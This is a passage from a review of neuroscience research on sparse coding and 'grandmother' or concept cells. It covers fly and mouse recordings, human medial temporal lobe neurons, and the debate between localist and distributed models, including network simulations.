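Andrew Lin, Gero Miesenböck and colleagues (2014) tested in fruit flies whether this sparseness matters for behaviour. On each side of a fly's brain, one large inhibitory neuron, called APL, receives signals from the Kenyon cells and inhibits them more strongly the more they fire. When the researchers disrupted this loop, each odour activated more Kenyon cells and the patterns for different odours became more alike. The flies could still learn to distinguish dissimilar odours, but not similar ones.

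Few other experiments have made a brain's code denser and then tested what the animal could learn. The result matches what the theory of associative memory predicts for overlapping patterns. However, disrupting the loop changed both sparseness and overlap, so the experiment does not separate their effects. In principle, more cells could be active without increasing the overlap between the patterns for similar odours, and flies with such a code might still discriminate well.

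### Discrimination and generalisation

Omri Barak, Mattia Rigotti and Stefano Fusi (2013) explained why an intermediate level of sparseness can be best, even if sparser patterns are easier to tell apart. An animal has to respond differently to situations that differ in an important way, but it also has to treat noisy versions of one situation as the same. This may be why Kenyon cells do not respond even more sparsely.

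They studied neurons that receive random mixtures of two sources of information, such as a stimulus and the context in which it appears. Each neuron fires if its total input exceeds a threshold, so raising the threshold makes the neurons respond to fewer situations. The table shows how this affects the overlap between patterns, measured as the share of the neurons active in one situation that are also active in another. It covers a simple case where each neuron adds up many randomly weighted inputs. The related situations share one of the two sources (a correlation of 0.5 between their inputs), while the noisy copies differ only slightly (a correlation of 0.9).

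| Active fraction | Overlap between related situations | Overlap between noisy copies |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 86% |
| 10% | 32% | 69% |
| 1% | 13% | 54% |

Reducing the share of active neurons from 50% to 10% halves the unwanted overlap between related situations and removes only a fifth of the useful overlap between noisy copies. Reducing it to 1% cuts the unwanted overlap further, but nearly half the active neurons change whenever the input is slightly noisy. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, only ten would be active at a time, so a few changes can make a familiar situation unrecognisable.

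Barak and colleagues calculated how well a neuron that receives the pattern as input could learn to classify many combinations. The best active fraction depended on the task, but it was close to 0.1 in all the realistic cases they analysed. This is near the 0.11 measured in locust Kenyon cells, although that figure depends on which odours the experimenters chose.

The model assumes random connections. If learning made each neuron represent a meaningful property, as in Földiák's example of "big cat" cells, noisy copies could keep most of their overlap even in a much sparser code. The value of 0.1 therefore applies best to circuits like the mushroom body, where the connections from projection neurons to Kenyon cells appear largely random.

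### Evidence against sparse coding

Pietro Berkes, Benjamin White and József Fiser (2009) tested whether V1 becomes sparser with experience, as Olshausen and Field's model does during training. They recorded from ferrets of different ages watching natural movies. Both population and lifetime sparseness decreased as the ferrets gained visual experience. In rats, responses were sparser under anaesthesia than when the animals were awake. If V1 actively maximised sparseness, one would expect sparseness to increase with experience and to be greater in awake animals.

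Joel Zylberberg and Michael DeWeese (2013) replied that some sparse coding models also become less sparse as they learn. In their simulations, each model neuron adjusted itself to maintain a target firing rate, much as in Földiák's network. Activity began very sparse and became somewhat denser, while the receptive fields came to resemble those in V1. The ferret results rule out the simple prediction that sparseness must increase with experience, but they leave open whether the adult cortex uses a sparse code. The reply also makes the theory harder to test, because different versions predict opposite changes in sparseness.

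In *Questioning the role of sparse coding in the brain* (2015), Anton Spanne and Henrik Jörntell argued that researchers had overlooked the drawbacks of sparseness, above all poorer generalisation. For instance, a neuron that controls arm movement must change its output smoothly as the arm moves through new positions. If each position activates a small, separate set of cells, learning about one position does not help with the next.

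They also argued that other mechanisms can provide fast learning and large memory capacity. If most synapses onto a neuron are silent (transmit no signal), the neuron can receive a dense pattern and respond to only a small part of it. Silent synapses are common in the cerebellum, whose smallest and most numerous neurons are granule cells. Howarth and colleagues base their energy budget on the estimate that 85% of the synapses from granule cells to Purkinje cells are silent after learning.

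The cerebellum is an awkward case for sparse coding, because Marr's theory of 1969 relied on sparse activity in granule cells. Laura Knogler and colleagues (2017) found dense activity in the granule cells of larval zebrafish. The energy argument is also weak for these cells. In Howarth and colleagues' budget, a rat granule cell that fires three times a second spends 71% of its signalling energy on staying at rest, so it costs only about 1.4 times as much as a silent one. With r = 1.4, Levy and Baxter's equation puts the best active fraction at about 44%. (Faster firing would lower it.)

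#### High-dimensional responses in V1

Carsen Stringer, Marius Pachitariu and colleagues (2019) studied the dimensionality of the code in the visual cortex of awake mice. They recorded about 10,000 neurons at once while showing each animal 2,800 natural images. They showed every image twice and kept only the part of the response that repeated, to separate responses to the images from other activity.

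They then applied principal component analysis to the neurons' responses. If each image activated a separate set of neurons equally strongly, the components would all have about the same variance. If all the neurons responded to a few shared properties, the first few components would account for nearly all the variance. The result was in between, with the variance of the nth component close to 1/n that of the first. With 1,000 components, the first ten would hold 39% of the variance under this rule, compared with 1% if all were equal.

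Stringer and colleagues proved that if the variance fell off much more slowly, the code could not be smooth, so tiny changes in an image would produce large changes in the pattern of activity. They concluded that V1 uses about as many dimensions as it can while still giving similar images similar responses. The proof concerns the same conflict between discrimination and generalisation that Barak and colleagues studied, but it does not assume sparse activity or random connections.

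These findings are evidence against a code that removes all correlations between neurons, which Barlow's original hypothesis would require in the absence of noise. They are compatible with sparse activity, and in the same recordings an average image drove only about 13% of the neurons more than two standard deviations above their baseline. Dimensionality and sparseness are separate properties, and a dense code can also have many dimensions.

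Later studies recorded from larger populations. Jason Manley, Alipasha Vaziri and colleagues (2024) imaged up to a million neurons across the mouse cortex and found that the number of dimensions in the activity kept growing with the number of neurons recorded. Half of the variance lay in 16 dimensions, which were related to the animals' behaviour. Much of the rest had no obvious link to what the mice were doing or sensing, so an experimenter counting the neurons that an image activates may include activity unrelated to the image.

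### How methods change the estimates

In visual cortex alone, the fraction of active neurons ranges from 0.5% in Tang and colleagues' macaques to 13% in Stringer and colleagues' mice. The studies differ in both species and definition of an active neuron. Stringer and colleagues counted responses two standard deviations above baseline, while Tang and colleagues counted responses above half the neuron's own peak.

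The second definition makes a neuron look more selective as the number of images grows. If a neuron's responses follow an exponential distribution, about 28% of them will exceed half its peak with ten images, about 11% with 68, and about 2% with 2,000. The neuron has not changed, but a larger set is more likely to include an image that evokes an unusually strong response, which raises the half-peak threshold. Its Treves–Rolls value would be close to 0.5 over any large set.

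The length of the counting window matters in a similar way. If every neuron fired at random at Lennie's average of 0.16 spikes per second, about 3% would fire at least once in 200 milliseconds and 80% in ten seconds. Calcium imaging, which Tang, Stringer and Manley and their colleagues all used, detects spikes through a slower change in fluorescence and can miss single spikes, so weakly active neurons may look silent.

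#### Cells that nobody records

Metal electrodes have the opposite bias, because experimenters usually lower them until spikes appear and so tend to find neurons that fire a lot. Lennie thought that spontaneously active cells were heavily over-represented in recordings from visual cortex for this reason. *Here's Why Your Brain Seems Mostly Dormant*, an article in Nautilus, makes the same point about people, noting that the cells researchers typically record in patients fire tens to hundreds of times per second, although the brain's energy supply allows an average of less than one spike per second.

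Leaving out silent cells can change the estimate by a factor of ten. When silent neurons are added to a population, its Treves–Rolls value falls by the same factor as the population grows. Rolls states that for every temporal cortex neuron that responded to the 68 images, at least ten did not. The responsive cells had a population value of 0.33 across images, and including ten silent cells for each of them lowers it to 0.03. The same recordings can therefore support a claim that the code is widely distributed or very sparse, depending on whether silent cells are counted.

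Some of the silent cells might be very selective neurons whose preferred stimulus the experimenter did not show. A neuron that responds to 1% of all images has about an even chance of staying silent through a set of 68, and one that responds to 0.1% has a 93% chance. If the experimenter drops the silent cells, the most selective neurons are therefore the most likely to be excluded. Rolls concedes that he cannot rule out such cells, but he replies that most cortical neurons fire occasionally without a stimulus, so an electrode can usually detect them and the experimenter can test them with many objects. No neuron his group tested this way responded to only one thing.

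The choice of stimuli can also make responses look denser or sparser than they would be in ordinary life. Rolls and Tovee recorded from neurons that preferred faces, and these neurons responded broadly to the faces they were tested with. Random textures might leave nearly all of the same neurons silent. Natural movies are a fairer sample of what an animal sees, but a movie shown on a screen to a restrained animal still leaves out most of what its brain normally deals with, including the animal's own movements.

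Better counts of silent cells are becoming possible. In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published recordings of about 75,000 neurons in the visual cortex of a mouse watching movies, together with an electron-microscope map of the same cubic millimetre of brain. The map includes cells whether or not they fired during the recording, so researchers can check how many neurons a measurement of sparseness left out.

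## Neurons that respond to one person or place, since 2005

Finding what a very selective neuron responds to is easier in human patients than in animals, because patients can tell researchers which people and places they know. The recordings come mostly from people with epilepsy, because nobody implants electrodes in a healthy person's brain for research.

### Recording single neurons in patients

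Drugs fail to control seizures in about a quarter of people with epilepsy. Surgeons can sometimes remove the tissue where the seizures begin. If scans and scalp recordings do not locate it, they first implant electrodes and wait for seizures, which takes from a few days to a couple of weeks. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014) describes how researchers record single neurons during this time. Nine wires, each 40 micrometres thick, run through every electrode and stick out a few millimetres at the tip. Eight of them record and one serves as a reference. Doctors choose the sites on medical grounds alone. The sites are often in the medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus and amygdala and that people need to form new memories of events.

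Each wire picks up spikes from several neurons. Software sorts the spikes by shape, since spikes from one neuron tend to look alike. A group that seems to come from one neuron is called a "single unit", and a group from several neurons that the software cannot separate is called a "multi-unit". In one 16-minute recording, a wire picked up 17,439 spikes. About 1% came from a neuron that fired for a picture of the Taj Mahal and was nearly silent otherwise. Its response showed up only after the researchers sorted the spikes, so cruder methods would have missed it.

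### The Jennifer Aniston and Halle Berry cells

Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, recorded from 343 single units and 650 multi-units in eight patients. Each of the 21 experiments had three stages:

1. In a screening session, the patient saw about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, some of them chosen after an interview. Each picture appeared six times, for one second. The patient pressed a key to indicate whether it showed a human face.
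2. The researchers looked for pictures that had made a unit respond. A response had to include at least two spikes between 300 and 1,000 milliseconds after the picture appeared, and to exceed the unit's average background by five standard deviations.
3. In a testing session soon afterwards, they showed three to eight different pictures of each person or thing that had evoked a response, mixed with other pictures.

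In the testing sessions, 132 of the 993 units responded to at least one picture. On average, these 132 units responded to 2.8% of the pictures.

One neuron in the hippocampus fired for all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston alone, but barely or not at all for the other 80 pictures, including those of her with the actor Brad Pitt. In another patient, a neuron responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, her written name, and pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, but not to other images of Catwoman. A unit in a third recording fired for the Sydney Opera House, the words "Sydney Opera", and the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the opera house.

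Quian Quiroga and colleagues measured this invariance by calculating how well a unit's firing separated pictures of one person or thing from all the other pictures. Their score is the probability that a randomly chosen picture of that person or thing evokes more spikes than a randomly chosen other picture. It is 0.5 for a unit that does not distinguish the two groups and 1 for a unit that separates them perfectly. The Aniston cell scored 1.00 and the Berry cell 0.99. A unit counted as invariant if it scored higher for its person or thing than for 99 random sets of pictures. Of the 132 responsive units, 51 met this criterion: 38 for people, six for landmarks, five for animals and two for foods. Eight of the 51 responded to two different people or things. Eight of the 132 responded to pictures of a person or thing and also to its written name.

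### How many things does one neuron respond to?

In *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (2006), Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues estimated *a*, the fraction of all the things a patient knows that would make such a neuron respond. They used an enlarged dataset of 1,425 units from 34 sessions with 11 patients, with an average of 42 units and 88 pictures per session.

1. They treated each response as all-or-none and assumed that neurons respond independently and all have the same a.
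2. Before looking at the data, they treated every value of a from 0 to 1 as equally likely.
3. For a given a, the number of pictures out of S that drive a neuron follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in S tosses of a biased coin.
4. Bayes' rule turns this around and gives the probability of each a after s responses. The density is (S + 1) × [S! / (s! (S − s)!)] × a^s × (1 − a)^(S − s).
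5. One neuron reveals little, so they extended the calculation to a whole session. It then used the number of units that responded to any picture and the number of pictures that drove any unit.
6. They averaged the resulting curves over the 34 sessions.

For a single neuron that responds to one of 88 pictures, the curve in step 4 peaks at 1.1% and has a mean of 2.2%. Data from that neuron alone could not show whether it responds to one thing in 200 or one in 20,000.

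With the threshold of five standard deviations, the average curve over all sessions peaked at 0.23% and had a mean of 0.54%. With a looser threshold of three standard deviations, the peak was 0.70% and the mean 1.2%. Waydo and colleagues concluded that a, the fraction of neurons that respond to a typical object, was most likely between 0.2% and 1%. They then assumed that the medial temporal lobes contain about a billion neurons and that an adult recognises 10,000 to 30,000 objects. If a is 0.54%, about five million neurons would fire for a typical object, and each neuron would respond to some 50 to 150 objects.

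A neuron that responds to only one of 88 pictures is weak evidence for a cell dedicated to one thing. Suppose a patient knows 20,000 things and a neuron responds to 0.54% of them, or 108. If the patient sees pictures of 88 of the 20,000 things, chosen at random, the neuron has a 62% chance of responding to none, a 30% chance of responding to exactly one, and an 8% chance of responding to two or more. Nearly four in five of such neurons that respond at all would therefore appear to be dedicated to one thing. A truly dedicated cell would respond to one of the 88 pictures only 0.4% of the time. The neuron that responds to 108 things is about 70 times as likely to respond to exactly one picture, so dedicated cells would have to be about 70 times as common for the two explanations to be equally probable.

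#### Biases in the estimate

Some of the recorded neurons may not represent objects at all, which would make the estimate of *a* too low. When Waydo and colleagues left out half of the unresponsive units, the mean rose from 0.54% to 0.9%.

They thought that the biases in the other direction were larger. In the rat hippocampus, 120 to 140 neurons lie within range of an electrode, but researchers typically identify only one to five units. If the remaining cells are very selective, the true a is much lower. The pictures also showed things the patients knew well. Rey and colleagues report that the patients' relatives and the researchers who worked with them were the most likely to evoke responses, followed by celebrities and then strangers. Waydo and colleagues therefore regarded their figures as an upper bound, at least for this kind of task. (Later studies of other tasks found denser codes.)

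The cells may instead signal that something is familiar or recent. The region might then represent only a few hundred things at a time. If it represented 300, a cell that responds to 0.54% of them would respond to fewer than two. Each cell could temporarily be close to dedicated to one thing, although millions of cells would still fire for each thing.

Later accounts give smaller numbers. Discover magazine reported in 2009 that the group put the fraction at about 0.1%, or a million neurons per image. In 2014 Rey and colleagues cited the 2006 study for an estimate of fewer than a million neurons, but the study's lowest figure, 0.23%, comes to more than two million.

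### Two populations of neurons

Collins and Jin, two physicists at Pennsylvania State University, objected to the assumption that all neurons have the same value of *a*. In *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*, they argued that a brain with grandmother cells must also have neurons with a distributed code, and that averaging the two kinds hides both.

Their first argument is that the brain could give each familiar person a neuron without needing extra neurons. The input to a memory system has to represent strangers as well as acquaintances, and only a distributed code has the capacity for that. Stored memories are different, because remembering a person means linking a face to a name and to everything else one knows about that person, and those links need synapses under any code. Collins and Jin assumed one bit of information per synapse and 10,000 synapses per neuron.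 If someone knows 5,000 people and stores 10,000 bits about each, the memories take up 50 million synapses, which is as many as 5,000 neurons have.

In Willshaw's network, a local code left almost every synapse unused because each item had a single input neuron and a single output neuron. Collins and Jin's dedicated cells sit between a distributed input and a distributed output, so each one uses many synapses. The argument removes one objection to grandmother cells but does not show that the brain has them. It also depends on how much people store about each thing, because sharing neurons between memories does save cells if a memory has far fewer than 10,000 bits.

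Their second argument uses the 2005 data. Collins and Jin estimated that the 993 units came from about 2,000 neurons. They took 81 of the units to have responded to two or more screening pictures, with an average of 4.1. A population that responds to 4% of pictures would produce these numbers, but it should also produce only about eight cells with exactly one response, and they counted 51. They concluded that the 43 extra cells belonged to a second population, which made up about 95% of the neurons and responded to roughly one picture in 4,400. After they allowed for 30 times as many neurons within range of the electrodes, most of them silent, the estimate fell to about one in 100,000, which would be selective enough for grandmother cells.

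The count of 51 is a mistake, because in the 2005 study it is the number of units that passed the invariance test, not the number that responded to a single screening picture. Magyar and Collins later repeated the analysis with better data, which listed how many units responded to no picture, one picture, two pictures and so on. A single value of a again fitted very badly. In the hippocampus, the best fit had 7% of the cells responding to 2.6% of the pictures and the other 93% responding to 0.1%. The fit was also good in the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus, but worse in the other two areas.

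There is good evidence that selectivity varies widely between neurons, and Waydo's average describes few of them. But if a person knows 10,000 to 30,000 things, a neuron that responds to 0.1% of them still responds to 10 to 30. To get down to one thing per neuron, we have to assume that nearly all the silent cells belong to the very selective population, though some silent cells may respond to no picture at all.

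### The 2008 case against grandmother cells

Quian Quiroga, Kreiman and colleagues (2008), in *Sparse but not ‘Grandmother-cell’ coding in the medial temporal lobe*, accepted that the neurons were sparse and abstract enough to be grandmother cells in principle, but argued that they probably were not. One reason was that if only one neuron in a billion stood for Jennifer Aniston, researchers who record from a few dozen units would almost certainly never find it.

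This rules out a single cell per person, which neither Konorski nor Lettvin had proposed. But even with Lettvin's 18,000 cells for each thing, a session with 42 units and 88 pictures would yield only about 0.07 responses, or one every 15 sessions. Waydo and colleagues found an average of 7.9 responsive units per session. To match that, each thing would need about 0.2% of the cells, and if no cell served two things, the cells could represent fewer than 500 things. Counting silent cells could raise this limit. Collins and Jin estimated that the electrodes could reach about 65 neurons for every unit recorded. If all of these were dedicated cells, the limit would be about 30,000 things.

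The group also noted that some neurons respond to more than one person or object. The Aniston cell later fired for Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*, and another cell responded to both the Eiffel Tower and the Tower of Pisa. The later dispute was partly about whether a cell for two related things could still count as localist. Their remaining argument, much like Mollon's about hand cells, is that a half-hour session covers only a tiny part of what a patient knows. Such limited testing can't prove that a cell responds to only one thing, but it isn't evidence that the cell responds to something else.

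### Are the responses graded?

A neuron that responds to every picture of Aniston might still fire more for some than for others. Neurons in monkey temporal cortex do this, and their firing rates carry information about which view of an object the animal sees. In the early human studies, participants saw each picture only six times, too few to compare responses to different pictures statistically.

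Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020), in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation*, presented each stimulus 30 times to six patients in Buenos Aires. For each person or other item they used three pictures, the written name and the name spoken by a computer. Of 450 units, 35 responded to a total of 47 identities.

When two pictures of the same person both evoked a response, response strength differed significantly in only 20% of pairs, and response delay differed significantly in 8%. A statistical decoder given the spike count from one trial could identify which picture the patient was seeing for only seven of the 35 units, but for 33 units a decoder could determine whether the patient was seeing someone the unit responded to. Rey and colleagues described the code as nearly binary. The responses may still differ slightly, because thirty trials may be too few to detect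 small differences.

The invariance was weaker across the senses. A written name evoked a response for 38% of the identities and a spoken name for 45%. Only 28% had responses to both names as well as invariance across pictures. When a unit responded to both a picture and the written name, the response delays differed in 44% of pairs.

Seven of the 35 units responded to more than one identity. In an earlier dataset from the same group, responses to two different people differed in strength in only 14% of pairs. A neuron that responds to both Bill and Hillary Clinton therefore does not usually indicate which of them is present, so the brain needs other neurons to tell them apart.

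Rey and colleagues combined these findings with earlier ones to estimate how much the sets of active neurons overlap:

| First stimulus | Second stimulus | Share of the same neurons that respond |
|---|---|---|
| Picture of Bill Clinton | Another picture of him | about 80% |
| Picture of Bill Clinton | His written name | about 40% |
| Picture of Bill Clinton | Picture of Hillary Clinton | about 4% |
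| Picture of Bill Clinton | Picture of the footballer Lionel Messi | under 1% |

These figures combine neurons and identities from several studies, and the Clintons and Messi are only examples. In Barak and colleagues' model, which had random connections and 1% of neurons active, a slight change in the input silenced nearly half of the active neurons. The human cells respond more consistently, even to quite different photographs of the same person or place. This suggests that learning has shaped their connections, as in Földiák's code, which represents inputs by their meaningful properties.

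### Concept cells and associations

Researchers now usually call these neurons concept cells. In *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026) describe them as building blocks of episodic memory, the memory of events in one's own life. A group of neurons represents each concept, much like Hebb's assemblies, and the groups for associated concepts partly overlap. A picture or a name activates some neurons in a group, and these activate the rest. The details of how a person looks or sounds remain in the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain.

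On this account, the cells serve memory more than recognition. People who have lost much of the medial temporal lobe on both sides can generally still perceive pictures normally. The cells also respond late, typically about 300 milliseconds after a picture appears, whereas neurons in the monkey's inferior temporal cortex respond after about 100. The human cells can also fire without a picture, when a patient imagines or recalls the person.

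Neighbouring concept cells usually respond to unrelated things, so they do not form the fields for faces or hands that Konorski expected of gnostic units. The things that a single cell responds to do not follow ordinary categories either. The cell that responded to Aniston and Kudrow did not respond to the other actors in *Friends*. Another responded to aeroplanes and to Leslie Nielsen, an actor in the film *Airplane!* Arruda and Quian Quiroga attribute such pairs to the patients' own experiences. They cite an experiment in which researchers repeatedly paired a picture that a neuron responded to with one that it did not, and the neuron began to respond to both. This is better evidence than the earlier examples, because a researcher can usually think of a connection between two things afterwards.

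In 2025 Runnan Cao and colleagues offered a different explanation for some of these combinations. They reported "feature neurons" in the amygdala and hippocampus that respond to faces with similar visual features, so a cell might fire for two people because they look alike. Arruda and Quian Quiroga reply that Cao's team showed each picture only once and accepted responses just two standard deviations above background, which would produce many false positives. They add that the cells responded after 438 milliseconds, too late for visual perception. A late response could still depend on visual features. Similar looks cannot explain responses to written or spoken names, but they may contribute to the firing of cells that respond only to pictures.

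## The dispute over grandmother cells, 2009 to 2020

Quian Quiroga's group concluded in 2008 that the very selective neurons it had recorded were probably not grandmother cells, but a few psychologists disagreed. Many of their models of reading, speech and memory have a separate unit for each word or object, so the question affected their work. The main alternative to these models was parallel distributed processing (PDP), the approach of Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, in which networks learn their own internal codes.

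### What localists claim

Page (2000), in *Connectionist modelling in psychology*, argued that psychologists had underrated models with local codes. Such models may also contain distributed codes. For example, a model of speech recognition can represent each sound by a pattern over many units and still be localist, as long as every familiar word has at least one unit of its own. That unit must respond most strongly to its own word but may also respond to others.

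In *Stipulating Versus Discovering Representations*, Plaut and McClelland replied that theorists who decide what each unit stands for have too much freedom. They preferred to train a network on a task and then examine the code it learned.

In 2009 the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers argued in *On the biological plausibility of grandmother cells* that brain recordings are compatible with localist models. The theory covers only familiar things and allows many copies of each cell. It depends on distinguishing what a neuron responds to from what it codes for. For example, the unit for "blue" in the interactive activation model of word recognition also responds to the input "blur". But it codes only for "blue", because "blur" activates its own unit more strongly and the model identifies the word by the more active unit. In the same way, a neuron that fired strongly for Jennifer Aniston and weakly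 for Lisa Kudrow could still be an Aniston cell.

Graded responses also weaken a well-known argument for distributed coding. In 1996 Abbott, Rolls and Tovee analysed recordings from 14 face-selective neurons in macaques. They estimated that N such neurons can distinguish about 3 × 2^(0.4N) faces with 50% accuracy, which is 12 faces for five neurons and 48 for ten. They took this exponential growth as evidence against grandmother cells, because the capacity of a local code grows only linearly with the number of cells.

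In *Localist models are compatible with information measures*, Page (2017) answered with the example of a cell that codes for a great-aunt. If she looks like the grandmother, the cell fires moderately for the grandmother and hardly at all for a huge wrestler. Its firing helps an observer tell those two apart, although it codes for neither, and each further cell adds more such information. Page simulated a localist network using 110 faces, each described by 50 numbers, and reproduced the pattern found in the monkeys, so the monkey data fit both localist and distributed codes.

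### Activity and knowledge

In their 2010 reply to Bowers, Plaut and McClelland took "codes for" to be a claim about knowledge, which a network stores in its connections, whereas the standard definitions of local and distributed codes concern activity. In the interactive activation model, only the connections of the "time" unit hold the knowledge that those four letters form a word. Deleting the unit removes that knowledge from the model. Yet the input "time" also partly activates the units for similar words, so recordings of activity alone do not show where the knowledge is stored.

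They added that Bowers had defined the grandmother cell hypothesis as a theory of how people recognise words, faces and objects by sight, so the most famous evidence, from cells in the human hippocampus, does not test it directly. This is a strong objection, since those cells seem to serve memory more than recognition.

Bowers had also treated dense coding as a core claim of PDP that sparse or local codes in trained networks would refute. Plaut and McClelland denied that PDP specifies any level of density. They regarded sparse codes as distributed codes and expected the task to determine how sparse a network becomes. Denser patterns help a network generalise when similar inputs need similar outputs, as in reading words aloud, while sparser patterns reduce interference when similar inputs need unrelated outputs, as in recognising faces. They also pointed out that most of the researchers Bowers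 cited for the view that dense coding is central to PDP were localists. On their account, sparse codes do not refute PDP, but PDP also predicts no particular density until someone specifies the task.

### How many things drive one neuron?

In 1992 Young and Yamane reported that one of 850 neurons in the temporal cortex of monkeys responded strongly to one of 27 faces and weakly to another. Plaut and McClelland asked what the other neurons were for. A localist would probably say that they code for faces the experimenters did not show. But then the selective neuron might also have responded to some of those faces. It might even have responded to a feature that only one of the 27 faces had but that is common among other faces.

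Waydo and colleagues estimated that a neuron in the human medial temporal lobe responds to some 50 to 150 things. Bowers suggested that these might all be the same person. Plaut and McClelland replied that the estimate concerns distinct people and objects. A cell that responds to 0.2% of them could respond to just one only if the patient knew at most 500 in total.

Quian Quiroga and Kreiman (2010), in *Measuring sparseness in the brain*, argued that it is hard to sort real data into distributed, localist and grandmother cell codes. They placed all three on one continuum and proposed describing each code by its measured sparseness. On their reading of the evidence, primary sensory areas may use distributed codes, while higher areas use sparser and more invariant ones.

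However, researchers cannot identify a local code from sparseness alone. To tell whether a neuron is dedicated to one thing, they also need to know how many things the person knows, which requires deciding what counts as a single thing.

### What counts as one thing?

Plaut and McClelland thought the localists' biggest problem was deciding what counts as a single thing with its own cell. McClelland's grandmother clearly does, but they also asked about a tulip on McClelland's dining table and a piece of toast that Bowers might have had for breakfast. Bowers would have seen that piece of toast only once, so recognising it must have depended on his experience with other toast.

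Toast varies in its bread, browning and topping. If a localist assigns one unit to toast in general, or to any narrower category of toast, that unit will still cover pieces that differ in ways that sometimes matter. A localist could instead assign a unit to every piece of toast ever eaten, with all these units helping to recognise the next piece. That spreads the knowledge over many units, and Plaut and McClelland no longer considered such a scheme localist. In a distributed code, similar pieces have overlapping patterns, and experience can change the overlap when a difference becomes important.

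In *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, Bowers quotes the 2010 rejoinder, according to which a grandmother cell only has to represent a class of familiar things that a person treats as equivalent. On this view, McClelland needs a cell for a particular tulip only if he can tell it from other tulips. Otherwise, a general tulip cell identifies it by firing above a threshold, and activity at lower levels of the visual system may account for how that tulip looks.

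The rejoinder answers the worry that the brain would run out of cells, but it relies more on distributed codes. If McClelland notices that striped tulips wilt first, his brain has to use the pattern of activity at lower levels until it acquires a cell for striped tulips.

A similar disagreement followed an experiment by Chang and Tsao in 2017. They found that face cells in monkeys respond to single dimensions of a 50-dimensional "face space", and that about 200 such cells together represent a face. They concluded that single cells do not encode individual faces. Bowers objected that the monkeys had never met the people in the pictures, and no localist expects a dedicated cell for a stranger. Bowers, Martin and Gale make the same objection in *Researchers Keep Rejecting Grandmother Cells after Running the Wrong Experiments*. The objection is fair, and it narrows the question to whether familiar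 faces have dedicated cells in addition to a distributed code that works for any face.

Localists disagree about definitions too. Bowers calls one's grandmother a "familiar category". Max Coltheart, another psychologist, commented that she is a single thing rather than a category, so a cell for even the narrowest category would not be a grandmother cell.

No recording could settle several of these disputes, because they are about definitions, such as whether "representation" refers to activity or knowledge, and whether a unit that responds weakly to other things is local. Other questions are factual, such as how many familiar things drive a neuron about as strongly as the one it responds to most, and whether the brain identifies a face by a few cells passing a threshold or by the whole pattern of activity. Bowers and colleagues used simulations to study another factual question, which is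 when networks learn dedicated units without anyone building them in.

### Networks that hold several words at once

Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2014), in *Neural networks learn highly selective representations*, proposed that short-term memory favours local codes because distributed patterns blend when several are active at once. They trained a recurrent network to hold several words at once. In such a network, units feed back to one another so that activity can persist. The network learned local codes for letters and words, and it learned more of them when it had to hold more words.

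In *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information*, Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015) then tested whether such a network can also handle new words. The network had 30 input units for speech sounds, 200 hidden units with recurrent connections, and 30 output units. Each word combined one of ten opening sounds, one of ten vowels and one of ten closing sounds, giving 1,000 possible words. The network had to repeat lists of up to nine words in order. Training continued until it recalled six familiar words about half the time, which took 3 million trials with a vocabulary of 30 words and 15 million with 300. For comparison, the researchers trained the same network on one word at a time.

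They scored each hidden unit by taking its lowest activity for any word with a given sound and subtracting its highest activity for any word without it. A score of 1 means the unit is fully on for every word with the sound and off for all others. The table counts units that scored above 0.1, along with four that were less active for their sound than for all other sounds.

| Training | Vocabulary | Recall of new words | Selective hidden units |
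|---|---|---|---|
| One word at a time | 30 | 81% | 0 |
| One word at a time | 300 | 100% | 0 |
| Lists | 30 | very poor | 0 |
| Lists | 300 | very good | 33 |

Bowers and colleagues attribute the difference between the two list conditions to how the network could resolve a blend. With 30 words, it could pick the most likely familiar words, so it failed on new ones. With 300 words, too many combinations fitted the same blend, so the network developed separate units for sounds. It could then recall new words because they were made of the same sounds. This result is evidence against the common view that generalisation requires distributed codes.

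However, these units were local for sounds, and a word contains three sounds, so the code for words was still distributed. The code for sounds also fell short of Page's definition. About a quarter of the 30 sounds had no selective unit, and with a stricter cut-off of 0.5, more than half had none. More than 80% of the hidden units were not selective for any sound.

When the researchers removed a unit that was active for a particular sound, the network failed on an average of 25% of the words with that sound and almost none of the others. But selective activity was a poor guide to where the network stored its knowledge, as Plaut and McClelland had warned. The five most selective units scored between 0.80 and 0.99, and removing any one of them caused errors on at most 16% of the relevant words. Removing a unit for the vowel "i" that scored only 0.42 caused errors on every word with that vowel.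 Some sounds had spare units, but the network also worked without its only unit for "x".

Bowers wrote that deep networks, which have many layers, learn grandmother cells too. But in 2020 Ella Gale, Bowers and colleagues found little sign of this in AlexNet, a 2012 network that classifies photographs. They compared several measures of selectivity and found that some made AlexNet's units look much more selective than they were. Even the most selective units missed many pictures of their preferred object or responded to many pictures of other things. None was nearly as selective as the best units in the recurrent networks.

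AlexNet processes one picture at a time, so this result is consistent with the idea that holding several items at once favours local codes. It also shows that training a network to recognise objects does not by itself produce grandmother cells. Vanegdom, Nikolaev and Garagnani conclude in *Standard feedforward neural nets cannot support cognitive superposition* that ordinary networks without feedback cannot hold several separately learned concepts at once.

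### Are concept cells grandmother cells?

Barwich argued in 2019 that concept cells are not grandmother cells. Concept cells respond to several things that a patient has learned to associate, whereas the idea of the grandmother cell came from hierarchical theories of vision. Barwich also cites an experiment with pictures that blended Bill Clinton and George Bush, in which the neurons' responses matched the person the patient reported seeing.

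Asim Roy, who defends localist theories, replied in a 2020 commentary that the two kinds of cell are the same. Gross's history describes the original grandmother cell as responding to input from several senses, and Roy argues that such a cell must learn by association. Roy is right that the way a cell learns does not distinguish the two kinds, since a cell could come to code for one thing or several whether or not it learns by association.

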